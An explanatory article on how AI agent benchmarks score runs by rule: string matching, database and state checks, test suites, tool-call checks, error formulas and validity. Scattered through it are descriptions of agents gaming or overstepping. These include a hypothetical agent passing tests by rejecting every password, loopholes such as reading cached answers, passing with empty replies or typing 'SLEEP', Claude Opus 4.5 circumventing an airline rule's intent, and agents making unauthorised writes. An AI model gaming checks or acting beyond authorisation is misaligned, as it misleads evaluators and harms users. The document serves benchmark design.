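# Scoring AI agents with fixed rules and counts: how exact matches, state checks, tool-call checks and cost metrics work, and what they miss

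## What it means to score an agent by rule

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, running code or operating software. Agents can change a customer's flight booking, repair a fault in a codebase or fill in forms on a website. Researchers measure how well agents work by writing tasks with success criteria, grouping the tasks into benchmarks, and reporting the share that an agent completes. A second program usually scores each attempt. It may compare the agent's answer with a stored string, inspect the database or files the agent left behind, compare the agent's tool calls with an expected list, or count steps, dollars and tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes). This scoring is rule-based because researchers fix the criteria in advance and no person or model judges the individual attempt.

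Terms differ between research groups, but the definitions in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* fit most of the literature. A task is one test, with fixed inputs and a stated standard for success. A run (Anthropic's word is "trial") is one attempt at a task, and its transcript, or trajectory, is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, though many benchmarks also include the agent's final answer. A grader is any logic that scores some aspect of the run, and one task can have several. The transcript and outcome may not match. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. Each test measures the language model together with the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls,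 so two teams can get different scores from the same model.

### Why a run is harder to score than an exam answer

A multiple-choice question has one right letter, so marking it takes a single comparison. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain that agent tasks are harder to mark because their complex set-up depends on a working environment and tools, and because their results are unstructured and may be prose, code or edited files.

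Take a customer who asks an airline agent to move a booking to the cheapest flight on Friday. Two flights may share the lowest fare. The agent may read the fare rules before it looks up the booking or afterwards, and it can report the change in any number of wordings. Whoever writes the check has to settle in advance which of these differences matter, and will probably miss some. Anthropic's engineers describe a flight-booking problem in the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench for which their model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the check as written, though the engineers thought the solution better for the customer. (The airline might see it differently.)

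Problems in an agent's environment, such as an expired login or a changed website layout, can also make it fail a task it could have done. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, treat a score as the output of a pipeline that runs from writing the task, through recording and checking the run, to reporting the result, and errors can enter at every stage. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, contrast agent evaluation with ordinary software testing, which deals with deterministic behaviour. An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so even a perfect check needs several runs per task to produce a stable score.

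### What the checks examine

Rule-based checks fall into four kinds according to the part of the run that they examine.

| What the check examines | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Compares the agent's reply with a reference answer | Does the reply contain the correct price? |
| Final state | Inspects the database, files or pages after the run, or runs tests on the code | Does the database hold the new reservation? |
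| Path | Compares the tools called, their arguments or their order with what the authors expected | Did the agent verify the customer's identity before it paid the refund? |
| Resources used | Counts steps, tool calls, tokens, time or money | Did the agent finish within ten turns? |

Checks on answers and states measure what the agent achieved, while checks on paths and resources measure how it got there. Mohammadi and colleagues instead group waiting time and cost with task completion as parts of overall performance, and treat tool use and planning as underlying capabilities. Anthropic's engineers advise grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated. But some requirements don't show up in the final state, and an identity check before a refund may be one of them.

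Many benchmarks combine several checks. Some add up weighted scores and compare the total with a threshold, while others pass a run only if it passes every check. Requiring every check to pass can reject more good runs than the individual error rates suggest. If three checks each accept 95% of good runs and their errors are independent, only about 86% of good runs pass all three.

The alternatives to rules are model judges and human graders. A model judge is a language model that reads the run or its result, usually with a written rubric, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, offers both text-matching and model-graded scoring, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. Much of the literature calls both rule-based and model-graded scoring "automated evaluation", so readers can't tell from that term alone whether a score came from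 a fixed rule or a model's judgment. Anthropic's engineers recommend rules where possible, model judges where the task needs flexibility, and people for occasional validation.

### The practical case for rules

The most obvious reason to score agents by rule is the number of runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts spent 89 hours reading complete records of tool-using agents for 496 tasks, or 10.8 minutes per task. At that pace, one person working full time would need about 3,900 hours, or two years, to read all 21,730 runs. A string comparison takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, so a team can repeat it after every change to its agent.

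A rule also gives the same verdict every time it receives the same record, which a model judge may not do. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times through LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark with a model judge, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread comes from the agent, which behaved differently between runs, and the experiment does not separate the agent's variation from the judge's. But the judging software also generated a new list of criteria for each task in every run, which a fixed rule never does.

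Rules are also easy to debug. When a result looks strange, an engineer can find the exact comparison that produced it. For example, the refund field may have held 40 instead of the required 45.

A rule can be applied consistently and still be inaccurate. If it wrongly fails every answer written as "$1,200" instead of "1200", a hundred more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Convenience can also change what people choose to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of evaluation bodies run by nine governments and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that automation favours whatever a machine can easily score over what the evaluator wanted to know. It asks evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,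 from the US standards institute NIST, says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

### False rejections and false acceptances

A check makes a false rejection (a false negative) when it fails a run that completed the task, and a false acceptance (a false positive) when it passes a run that did not. Counting these errors requires a more reliable verdict to compare against. Vaghasiya and colleagues used the verdicts of three experts, who read the complete records and resolved their disagreements.

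Imagine 100 runs, of which 60 truly succeeded, and a check that accepts three quarters of the successes and a tenth of the failures.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run did the task | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Run did not do the task | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

Recall is the share of truly successful runs that the check accepts (45 of 60, or 75%). Precision is the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded (45 of 49, or 92%). Researchers also quote other ratios from the same table, and they are easy to mix up. Dong and colleagues, for instance, audited only runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. Such an audit gives the share of rejections that are wrong, which here is 15 of 51, or 29%. It does not give the share of successes that the check rejects (15 of 60, or 25%) or any information about false acceptances.

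Precision also depends on how good the agent is. If a weak agent succeeds in only 10 of 100 runs, the same check accepts on average 7.5 of those successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so precision drops to 45%.

### How errors change a score

Let p be an agent's true success rate, r the share of its successes that the check accepts (the recall), and f the share of its failures that the check accepts. Every accepted run is either a success that got through or a failure that slipped past, so:

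observed score = r·p + f·(1 − p)

With r = 0.75 and f = 0.10, an agent that truly completes 60% of its tasks scores 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 49%. An agent that completes 70% scores 55.5%. The real gap of 10 points has shrunk to 6.5. In general the check multiplies the gap by r − f, here 0.65. As long as r is larger than f and both are the same for every agent, differences shrink but the expected order survives. (These values are invented; researchers who re-graded real runs have measured precision and recall for several benchmarks.)

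Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for model judges, but the derivation doesn't require the grader to be a model. They point out that the direction of the error depends on the agent's true success rate, p. The two kinds of mistake cancel when p = f / (f + 1 − r), which for the numbers above is 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29%. The check overstates the success of agents below that level and understates the success of agents above it, so the same check can go from overstating to understating as agents improve.

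If r and f are known, the formula can also be solved for p: p = (observed score − f) / (r − f). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimates of prevalence, the share of a population that has some condition. Estimating r and f requires runs that people have labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, even with an unlimited supply of automatically scored responses, it takes about 200 human labels to get the confidence interval around the corrected score below ten points. At the 10.8 minutes per task that Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed, those labels would take 36 hours.

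The problem is worse when r or f differs between agents, because the check can then rank them in the wrong order. For example, two agents each complete 60% of their tasks, and f is 0.10 for both. The first writes amounts in the expected format and has an r of 0.90. The second writes them out in words and has an r of 0.75. They score 58% and 49%, a difference of nine points. If the second agent completed 70% of its tasks instead, it would score 55.5% and still rank below the first.

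Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows that the measured difference between two groups is off by the difference between their signed errors, where each group's signed error is f·(1 − p) − (1 − r)·p. This can widen, shrink or reverse the gap between the groups, even when the scorer's overall accuracy is good. Crayton's data come from chat prompts, not agents. In a balanced audit, an automatic scorer reached an F1 (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 0.916, but on 300 matched cases it put two prompts 9.3 points apart, while the reference rater put them 2.3 points apart. The reference rater was itself a language model, so the seven-point discrepancy shows how much the two raters disagreed, not how far the scorer was from the truth. Correcting a check can also change agent rankings. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026)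 describes a case on τ²-bench in which a corrected evaluator moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Using the formula assumes that success at the task is what we want to measure. Zhu and colleagues separate this assumption from the accuracy of the check. A benchmark has outcome validity when a positive result is equivalent to success at the task, which in the formula means r = 1 and f = 0. It has task validity when an agent can solve the task if and only if the agent has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven lacked outcome validity and seven lacked task validity.

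Outcome validity and task validity are both if-and-only-if conditions, so each can fail in two ways. Outcome validity fails when the check rejects a correct result or accepts a wrong one. Task validity fails when a capable agent cannot finish the task, or when an incapable one can. Dong and colleagues found a desktop task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data, so no agent could answer it. Zhu and colleagues describe the opposite fault in KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors. The test software left the correct results in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them instead of computing them. The check may compare results perfectly, but a pass is not evidence of skill if the program could have copied the answers.

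The two conditions are not always easy to separate. An agent that returns only empty replies can pass some tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a task validity problem, though one could equally call it a false acceptance. The remedies are easier to distinguish, since a false rejection calls for a better check, while the battery task needs a different machine or must be removed.

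## Checks on the final answer and the final state

The simplest way to score a run is to compare the agent's reply with a stored answer. The benchmark *WebArena* (2023) uses this check and most of the other common ones to score 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for web agents and uses WebArena's three evaluators for its own harder tasks. `string_match` compares the agent's written reply with a reference answer. `url_match` compares the address of the agent's final page with an expected address. `program_html` reads chosen parts of a web page to check whether the agent made the right change.

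### Matching text

One WebArena task asks for the customer with the most cancellations in a shop's history, and the reference answer is "Samantha Jones". `string_match` has three modes. `exact_match` passes only a reply identical to the reference, `must_include` passes any reply that contains it, and `fuzzy_match` asks a language model whether the two mean the same thing. WebArena uses `exact_match` for this task, but it is useful to put several replies through all three. (The last column gives the verdict a competent model ought to reach.)

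| Reply | `exact_match` | `must_include` | `fuzzy_match` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha Jones | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The customer is Samantha Jones. | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Jones, Samantha | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It is not Samantha Jones. | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Samantha Jones, Ann Lee or Omar Diaz | Fail | Pass | Fail |

`exact_match` rejects two correct replies because of extra words or a different word order. `must_include` allows extra words, but it also accepts a reply that denies the correct answer and one that lists guesses. Zhu and colleagues warn benchmark authors about all of these problems and add that a reference answer should be too complex for an agent to guess.

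The other two evaluators don't use the reply. If the task were to open Samantha Jones's account page, an agent that replied "The customer is Samantha Jones." would still fail `url_match` if the browser was at the wrong address. If the task were to post her name on the forum, `program_html` would check whether the post contained it.

`program_html` first fetches the relevant content with a locator, which can be a database query, a call to the website or a short script that picks out part of the page. It then compares that content with the reference, using `exact_match` or `must_include`. One task tells the agent to post a question about "whether I need a car in NYC". The locator finds the newest post, and the check requires "/f/nyc" in its address and "a car in NYC" in its text. An agent that posts "Do I need a car in New York City?" in the right forum fails.

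A task can use more than one evaluator. According to OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, the original software multiplies their scores, so a single zero fails the run. The software also lets task writers list alternative strings for `must_include`, but this helps only when an answer uses an alternative they listed.

Many scoring programs normalise both strings, which means putting them into a standard form, before comparing them. They may convert letters to lower case, strip spaces and punctuation, turn "$1,200.00" into the number 1200, and turn "4 March 2026" into "2026-03-04". This removes many false rejections, but the rules have to suit the kind of value being compared. For example, "03/04/2026" could mean 4 March or 3 April, depending on whether the date is in American or British format. Lower-casing is harmless for a customer's name, but it would make passwords that differ only in case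 look the same. *WebArena Verified*, a corrected version of WebArena, replaces substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of value.

Another remedy is to state the required format in the task. Miyai and colleagues add instructions such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words." Zhu and colleagues count a reply that ignores such an instruction as a real failure. That seems fair, but the task then also tests whether the agent follows formatting instructions. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM Based Evaluation* rewrites questions that have no single answer. For example, it replaces a request for the main criticisms of a product with a request for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can mark the new version exactly, but the agent no longer has to judge which criticisms matter.

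`fuzzy_match` uses a language model to grade answers that vary too much for these methods. One WebArena task asks for the walking and driving times between two places, with references of 2h58min and 21min. A model can accept "2 hour 58 minutes" or "2:58", and it can detect swapped times, which a search for both strings would miss. But part of WebArena's score then depends on which model does the grading. The original evaluator used GPT-4, Miyai and colleagues used GPT-4o, and *Surfer 2* (2025) used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, so their scores may differ even if their agents gave identical replies.

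None of these methods helps if the reference answer is wrong or too narrow. Miyai and colleagues describe a WebArena task that tells the agent to buy the highest rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that the site can't sort by rating and has too many products to go through. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and was marked as failing. WebArena deliberately includes some impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, where the correct response is that the task can't be done. It looks as if WebArena's creators thought the shopping task was impossible too, and the agent found a reasonable way to do it.

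### Comparing the whole database

If an agent's job is to change something, a scorer needs to check the resulting state as well as what the agent wrote. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores customer-service agents mainly by the final state of a database. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it while calling tools that read and write the records of a shop or an airline. For each task, annotators list the write actions a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, a program compares the agent's database with the one those actions produce. It also searches the agent's messages for required strings. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the task score is the product of the two.

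In one retail task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The annotation contains a single write action, which returns the bottle and refunds a particular credit card, and two required strings, "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up records in any order and phrase its messages however it likes, but it fails if it sends the refund to another card or also exchanges the chair. The text check uses substring matching, so it rejects "about $54" but would accept "$154.04" as containing "54.04".

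Comparing the final database against a single reference only works if each task has one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues wrote the simulated customers' instructions to ensure this. They note that if an instruction doesn't name a payment method, the customer may choose different ones in different runs, and the final databases will differ. To find such gaps, they ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and examined every task with a low success rate. As a result, the customers have unusually complete preferences. The check wouldn't work for a customer who says "any flight on Friday is fine", because more than one final database could be correct.

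An exact comparison catches unrequested changes anywhere in the database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies the same method to 507 business cases and reports which fields differ, so a developer can see, for example, that the agent opened a duplicate support ticket. In 30 cases, it also checks the final reply against a written yes-or-no criterion, because the database alone can't show whether every task requirement was met.

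### Testing selected parts of the state

AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, tests properties of the final database instead. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's 750 tasks use simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Venmo and Spotify and take an average of 9.8 calls to the apps. Each task has several assertions about the database that must all hold if the agent did the task correctly. For a request to pay a flatmate $20, the assertions might require one new payment, of that amount, to that person. An agent can satisfy them by any sequence of actions, and details they don't cover can vary. AppWorld also tests for unwanted changes, so an agent that makes the payment but also deletes an email should fail.

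A check that required identical databases could fail a run over a random value, such as a password-reset code, even though different codes can be valid. Letting some details vary avoids this. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs under two settings of the random number generator. In four cases, the two settings produced different rows in the phone app's tables, with differences in users' password-reset codes and text messages, but AppWorld's checker returned the same verdict and the same number of passed tests. Liu and Lu do not regard this as a grading error, because the checker tests the stated requirements and not every stored field.

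*OSWorld* (2024) tests agents on 369 tasks across a whole Ubuntu desktop, where there may be no single database to inspect. Each task has its own scoring configuration. When the agent stops, the software may first save an open document or restart an application so that the agent's work reaches the disk. A "getter" function then extracts the relevant evidence, such as a spreadsheet, a settings file or the text in a window, and an "evaluator" function checks whether it meets the goal. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine and the evaluator looks for any that belong to Amazon. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by declaring failure.

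The OSWorld team wrote 134 different evaluation functions and spent about two hours per task developing and examining them. Some of the functions had to read applications' internal files, and checking email accounts in Thunderbird involved decrypting account data. But Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had since broken 13 of the 46 problems in OSWorld's Chrome section, often because the evaluator looked for page elements that had moved or disappeared.

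Scripts like these reject correct work if the agent saves it somewhere they don't check. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) describes an agent that produced a good briefing on a company's competitors but saved the calendar entries to an .ics file and the notes to a Markdown file. The check expected events in Apple Calendar and an entry in Apple Notes, so the run didn't pass. *STAGE-Claw* defends the verdict by arguing that a file describing an event is not an event in the calendar. Someone who relied on the calendar for a reminder would not get one. That defence holds only if the agent knew where to put the work. According to Anthropic's guide, an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found a case where it doesn't hold. A task can ask for a script without naming a file path while its tests check only one location, so an agent that saves a perfect script elsewhere fails.

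### Test suites for code

A coding agent's final state is the repository it has edited, and running tests is one way to check it. SWE-bench gives agents a software project and a description of a fault that a real user reported, then scores the edited code with two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the edit, to show that the agent repaired the fault. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and must still pass after the edit, to show that the agent didn't break anything else they cover. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

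A hypothetical task in Anthropic's guide shows why both groups of tests are necessary. A login system lets people in when the password field is empty, and two tests check that it rejects an empty password and a missing one. An agent could make both failing tests pass by changing the system to reject every password. Only an existing test that logs in with a correct password would catch this.

Tests can also reject a correct repair. Suppose that the project's developers fixed the login fault with a new function called `is_blank_password`, and wrote a test that calls it by name. An agent that puts the same logic directly into the login code will fail, since the test can't find the function. If the fault report never mentioned that name, the agent had no way to know it. The same thing happens when a test demands the exact wording of an error message. (Researchers who audited coding benchmarks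 have counted how often such faults occur.)

Tests can also pass faulty code, because they cover only the inputs their authors chose. If no test includes a password made of spaces, a repair that wrongly accepts one will pass. Tests don't measure whether the code is readable or whether the agent added 300 unnecessary lines.

### What an end-state check misses

Many checks on the final state test whether an agent completed its task, but not whether it stayed within its instructions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks for both in 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Each task has a list of conditions for success and a separate list of changes the user authorised. A program replays every successful write from the run's record on the starting data to check the success conditions, and flags any write that is not on the authorised list. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply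 to a customer's email about an outage. The agent replies, but also comments on a linked internal ticket without being asked.

Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the success conditions also included an unauthorised write. That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary requests, because it includes deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the agent should ask a question before it acts. These tasks have no success conditions, so every run on them counts as successful. Without them, the figure is 4.1%. The ambiguous tasks don't explain the differences between models as easily. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the success conditions at almost the same rate (87.6% and 88.1%), but made unauthorised writes in 23.9% and 7.5% of all runs.

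Comparing the whole database, as τ-bench does, would detect the extra ticket comment, which a list of conditions about the email reply would miss. Exact comparison detects more side effects but also rejects more valid alternatives.

Even a complete comparison of the final data doesn't show how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass τ-bench without succeeding, because it might issue a refund without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. The database is the same either way. It is also the same if an agent reads another customer's private records, or cancels a booking by mistake and restores it exactly. Checks on written answers can miss similar errors. *GroundEval* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to answer a question as of 5 March but relies on a document from 12 March. The answer may be true, but the agent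 used information it shouldn't have had. A program has to inspect the record of the agent's actions to detect any of these errors.

### The flight that Claude Opus 4.5 changed

The loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench suggests that an agent can succeed without passing, although Yao and colleagues say that a pass "might be" a necessary condition for success. The airline's policy in that benchmark forbids changes to basic economy bookings. In the example from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, a distressed customer with such a booking wants to fly two days later. The benchmark counts a refusal as the correct response.

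Claude Opus 4.5 instead found another clause in the policy: "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." It reasoned that it could upgrade the customer to ordinary economy and then change the flights, which the policy allows for ordinary economy. The check failed the run, even though the customer would have got the new date by paying more.

Anthropic's system card for the model, a longer technical report, describes a second route that the model found in other runs. The model cancelled the basic economy booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". It took these routes without being told to look for them, and the behaviour persisted across several versions of the model during training. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned the customer's distress. For example, it wrote "This is heartbreaking"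 when a customer needed to travel at another time after a death in the family.

Anthropic presents the behaviour differently in the two documents. The launch post calls the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution and says that the benchmark marked it as a failure because its designers hadn't anticipated it. On this reading the verdict is a false rejection, because the customer got what they needed, the model followed every written rule, and the airline was paid for the upgrade. Airlines do sell flexibility as part of more expensive fares.

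The system card is more critical. It says the model reached an outcome the policy was meant to prevent, and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of its instructions. Even the launch post acknowledges that, in other settings, similar behaviour could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

Which reading is more convincing depends on the route. An upgrade that the customer pays for and keeps looks like an ordinary sale. But the system card mentions that the model could also move the customer back to basic economy afterwards, which would leave the airline's restriction with almost no effect. Cancelling and rebooking is harder to judge, because Yao and colleagues illustrate correct behaviour in the original τ-bench with an agent that does nearly the same. The agent refuses to change a basic economy flight, then offers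 to cancel it and book another, since the customer bought the ticket less than 24 hours ago and the policy still allows cancellation. So this route is a breach only if the cancellation itself breaks the rules, or if the airline meant to rule out the whole sequence.

Anthropic tested whether the model would respect a clearer rule. When the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model had been following the policy as written, and that the policy was incomplete. It doesn't settle what a good agent should do when a policy is incomplete. The state check can't settle that either, because it can't distinguish a run that took the permitted steps from one that broke the rule outright. Both would score zero, since both would leave a changed booking where the reference database has an unchanged one.

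Anthropic recommends against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies. It also wrote a corrected version, on which Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% and the older Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70.0% to 77.4%. The corrections covered several kinds of fault, so the loopholes account for an unknown part of the change, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in scoring well on the test it was correcting. Still, a near tie became a ten-point lead, as one would expect if the old check rejected more of the stronger model's successes.

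### Designing a state check

Zhu and colleagues propose three rules for such checks. The reference should include every end state an agent could reach by doing the task properly. The check should inspect irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, to reveal side effects. The target should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it through random or trivial changes.

Under the first rule, τ²-bench would have had to either add the booking changed through the upgrade route to its list of accepted outcomes or rewrite the policy to exclude it. Listing every accepted outcome quickly becomes impractical, though. If a customer will accept any of four flights and any of 20 free seats on each, 80 different final databases are correct.

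It's usually easier to write conditions for the parts that may vary and demand an exact match everywhere else. The check for this customer could require one new booking on any of the four flights and no other changes. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of older office and medical software, does something similar for patient records by comparing the database before and after the run and accepting only the intended changes to rows or fields. Authors also need to exempt values that change by themselves, such as timestamps and the random reset codes in AppWorld.

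Planting a fault in a correct run can show whether a check inspects enough. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) does this by repeating a write action, such as sending a payment. If the benchmark still passes the run, a separate program examines the saved data to see whether the repeated action had an effect, because some repeated calls do nothing. In AppWorld, 33 of the runs that passed showed no additional writes, so the study leaves them unconfirmed instead of counting them as loopholes.

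Zhu and colleagues found a check that was too easy to pass in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause if a guess about its contents is correct, so the attacker can learn the answer from the delay. The benchmark checked for this attack by searching the database's log for the command `SLEEP`. An agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. The τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass with empty replies have a similar weakness, since their correct final state is the same as their starting state.

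### Inferring the state when there is no backend

All of these checks need a working environment with data to inspect, and building one takes a lot of work. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, by Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal (2026), cites AppWorld's figures of about 100,000 lines of code over 14 months. The paper proposes using language models in place of the software, an approach it calls proxy state-based evaluation.

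Each test starts with a written scenario, which contains the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the starting records, the expected final records and the expected behaviour of the agent. One model plays the customer and others simulate the tools, generating plausible responses that fit the records. After each tool call, a "state tracker" model processes the whole conversation so far and records what the database would now contain. If the customer asks to add $100 to a balance and the simulated tool reports success, the tracker raises the recorded balance by $100. Another model compares the final records and the agent's messages with the scenario and judges whether the agent completed the goal.

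Chuang and colleagues report that the judges agree with people more than 90% of the time. Agreement was lower on the most important judgement, whether the agent had completed the goal. Two experts and the model all agreed on this in 82.7% of 50 conversations, compared with 94.7% for each of two questions about whether the simulators had made things up. This measure is strict, since disagreement between the two experts also lowers the score. In a separate sample of 50 tool calls, the tracker recorded the correct state 92% of the time.

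The choice of judge also affects the scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the original judge, the five agents' completion rates fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, although their order stayed the same. A company can therefore use the scores to decide which of its agents is better, but they are much less useful for estimating how often an agent will fail its customers.

The approach keeps one advantage of a state check, because the tracker relies on the tools' responses rather than the agent's claim that it has finished. But a model generates those responses. If the real payment system would have rejected a transfer for a reason that nobody wrote into the scenario, the simulated tool may still report success, and the tracker will then record the payment.

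## Checks on tool calls and the order of steps

The record of an agent's tool calls shows whether it read the refund policy before it paid a refund, which the final state doesn't show. Each call names a function and gives values for its arguments, so a program can inspect it more easily than prose. The simplest check tests whether the agent called a named tool at any point in the run, as `ToolCalled` does in Strands Agents' *Deterministic evaluators*. Stricter checks examine the arguments of each call or compare the whole sequence of calls with a reference path.

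### Checking one call

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark they call the de facto standard for testing tool calls. Each item gives a model a request and a description of one or more functions, and the model has to write the correct call. In an item shown in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial copy of the benchmark for UK AISI's Inspect software, the user wants the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The function `calc_binomial_probability` requires an integer `n` for the number of trials, an integer `k` for the number of successes, and a decimal `p` for the probability of success. The expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

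A string comparison would reject a call that gave the same arguments in another order. The leaderboard's main method instead parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from code once it has discarded spaces and punctuation. A program then checks the function's name, the required arguments, their types and their values. As *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) puts it, this tolerates differences in argument order and formatting but stays strict about types. The leaderboard also has items, including the one about the die, for which it runs the call and checks the result. The two methods usually agree, but not always:

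| Arguments in the model's call | Syntax-tree match | Result after running the call |
|---|---|---|
| `n=20, k=5, p=0.6` | Pass | Pass |
| `p=0.6, n=20, k=5` | Pass | Pass |
| `n=20, k=5` | Fail (no `p`) | Fail |
| `n=20, k=6, p=0.6` | Fail (wrong value) | Fail |
| `n=20, k=15, p=0.4` | Fail (wrong values) | Pass |

The last call computes the chance that exactly 15 rolls are not sixes. That is the same event as rolling five sixes, so the answer is also 0.13%, but comparing the arguments can't show that the calls are equivalent.

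Authors can make the match less strict by listing several accepted values for an argument, such as "New York" and "NYC" for a city, but this feature has caused errors. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system for routing requests between models, reports a case in which the argument was itself a list of lists. The checker treated the outer list as a set of alternative answers, so a call identical to the reference could never match. The checker crashed on another correct call, which contained a list of objects (course names with grades), because its table of types had no entry for objects.

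Some of these checks are deliberately strict. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), list elements must be in the expected order, and a request that needs several calls passes only if all of them match. If a user asks for the weather in three cities and the model gets only two of the calls right, it scores zero.

*CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of 109 conversations, gives partial credit instead. It compares the parts of the tree one by one and scores text arguments with AlignScore, a model that rates how well two texts agree. This helps with arguments that have no single correct wording, such as the body of an email, but it means the score is no longer purely rule-based. The score also still depends on the reference calls being correct. When the *Switchcraft* team adopted the benchmark's 506 entries, they found that some reference calls used the wrong function or had values that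 didn't fit the conversation.

*RGFC* (2026) checks a tool call without comparing it to a reference call. It checks in stages whether the function exists, whether the required arguments are present, and whether each value appears in the user's request. The stages show where a call went wrong, and the last one catches invented values. But a number in the call must match a number in the request. Read literally, that rule would reject the correct call about the die, because the user wrote "60%" and "five" where the function needs 0.6 and 5. *RGFC* exempts some values that a model has to infer, such as a stock ticker worked out from a company's name.

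### Why the leaderboard added other checks

Single calls have become too easy to distinguish good models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that a small model scored 95.5% on the Berkeley leaderboard's simple Python calls before any extra training, but solved only 26.0% of its basic multi-turn conversations. According to Gorilla's official software page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, version 1 of the benchmark used syntax-tree matching, version 2 added functions and requests contributed by users, version 3 added multi-turn conversations, and version 4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. *LoopTool* (2025) reports that 1,000 of the 4,951 test cases in version 3 are multi-turn.

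Matching every call against a reference works poorly in a long conversation because different calls can produce the same result. If a user asks an agent to rename a report and move it into a new folder, the agent can do this in either order or with one command. Version 3 therefore compares the state of the simulated system at the end of each turn with the expected state.

If the user only asks how many files a folder contains, an agent that does nothing still passes the state check. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) defines response-based scoring as a check for the minimal sequence of calls needed to produce the requested information, so it would catch this failure. The agent can make other calls too, so it can explore without failing.

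### Valid calls and finished tasks

Some benchmarks report how many of an agent's calls were well formed, whether or not they were the right ones. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Bench*, give agents access to 250 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. They calculate three rates:

- Name validity is the share of all calls that name a tool that exists.
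- Schema compliance is the share of those valid-name calls whose arguments fit the tool's declared format.
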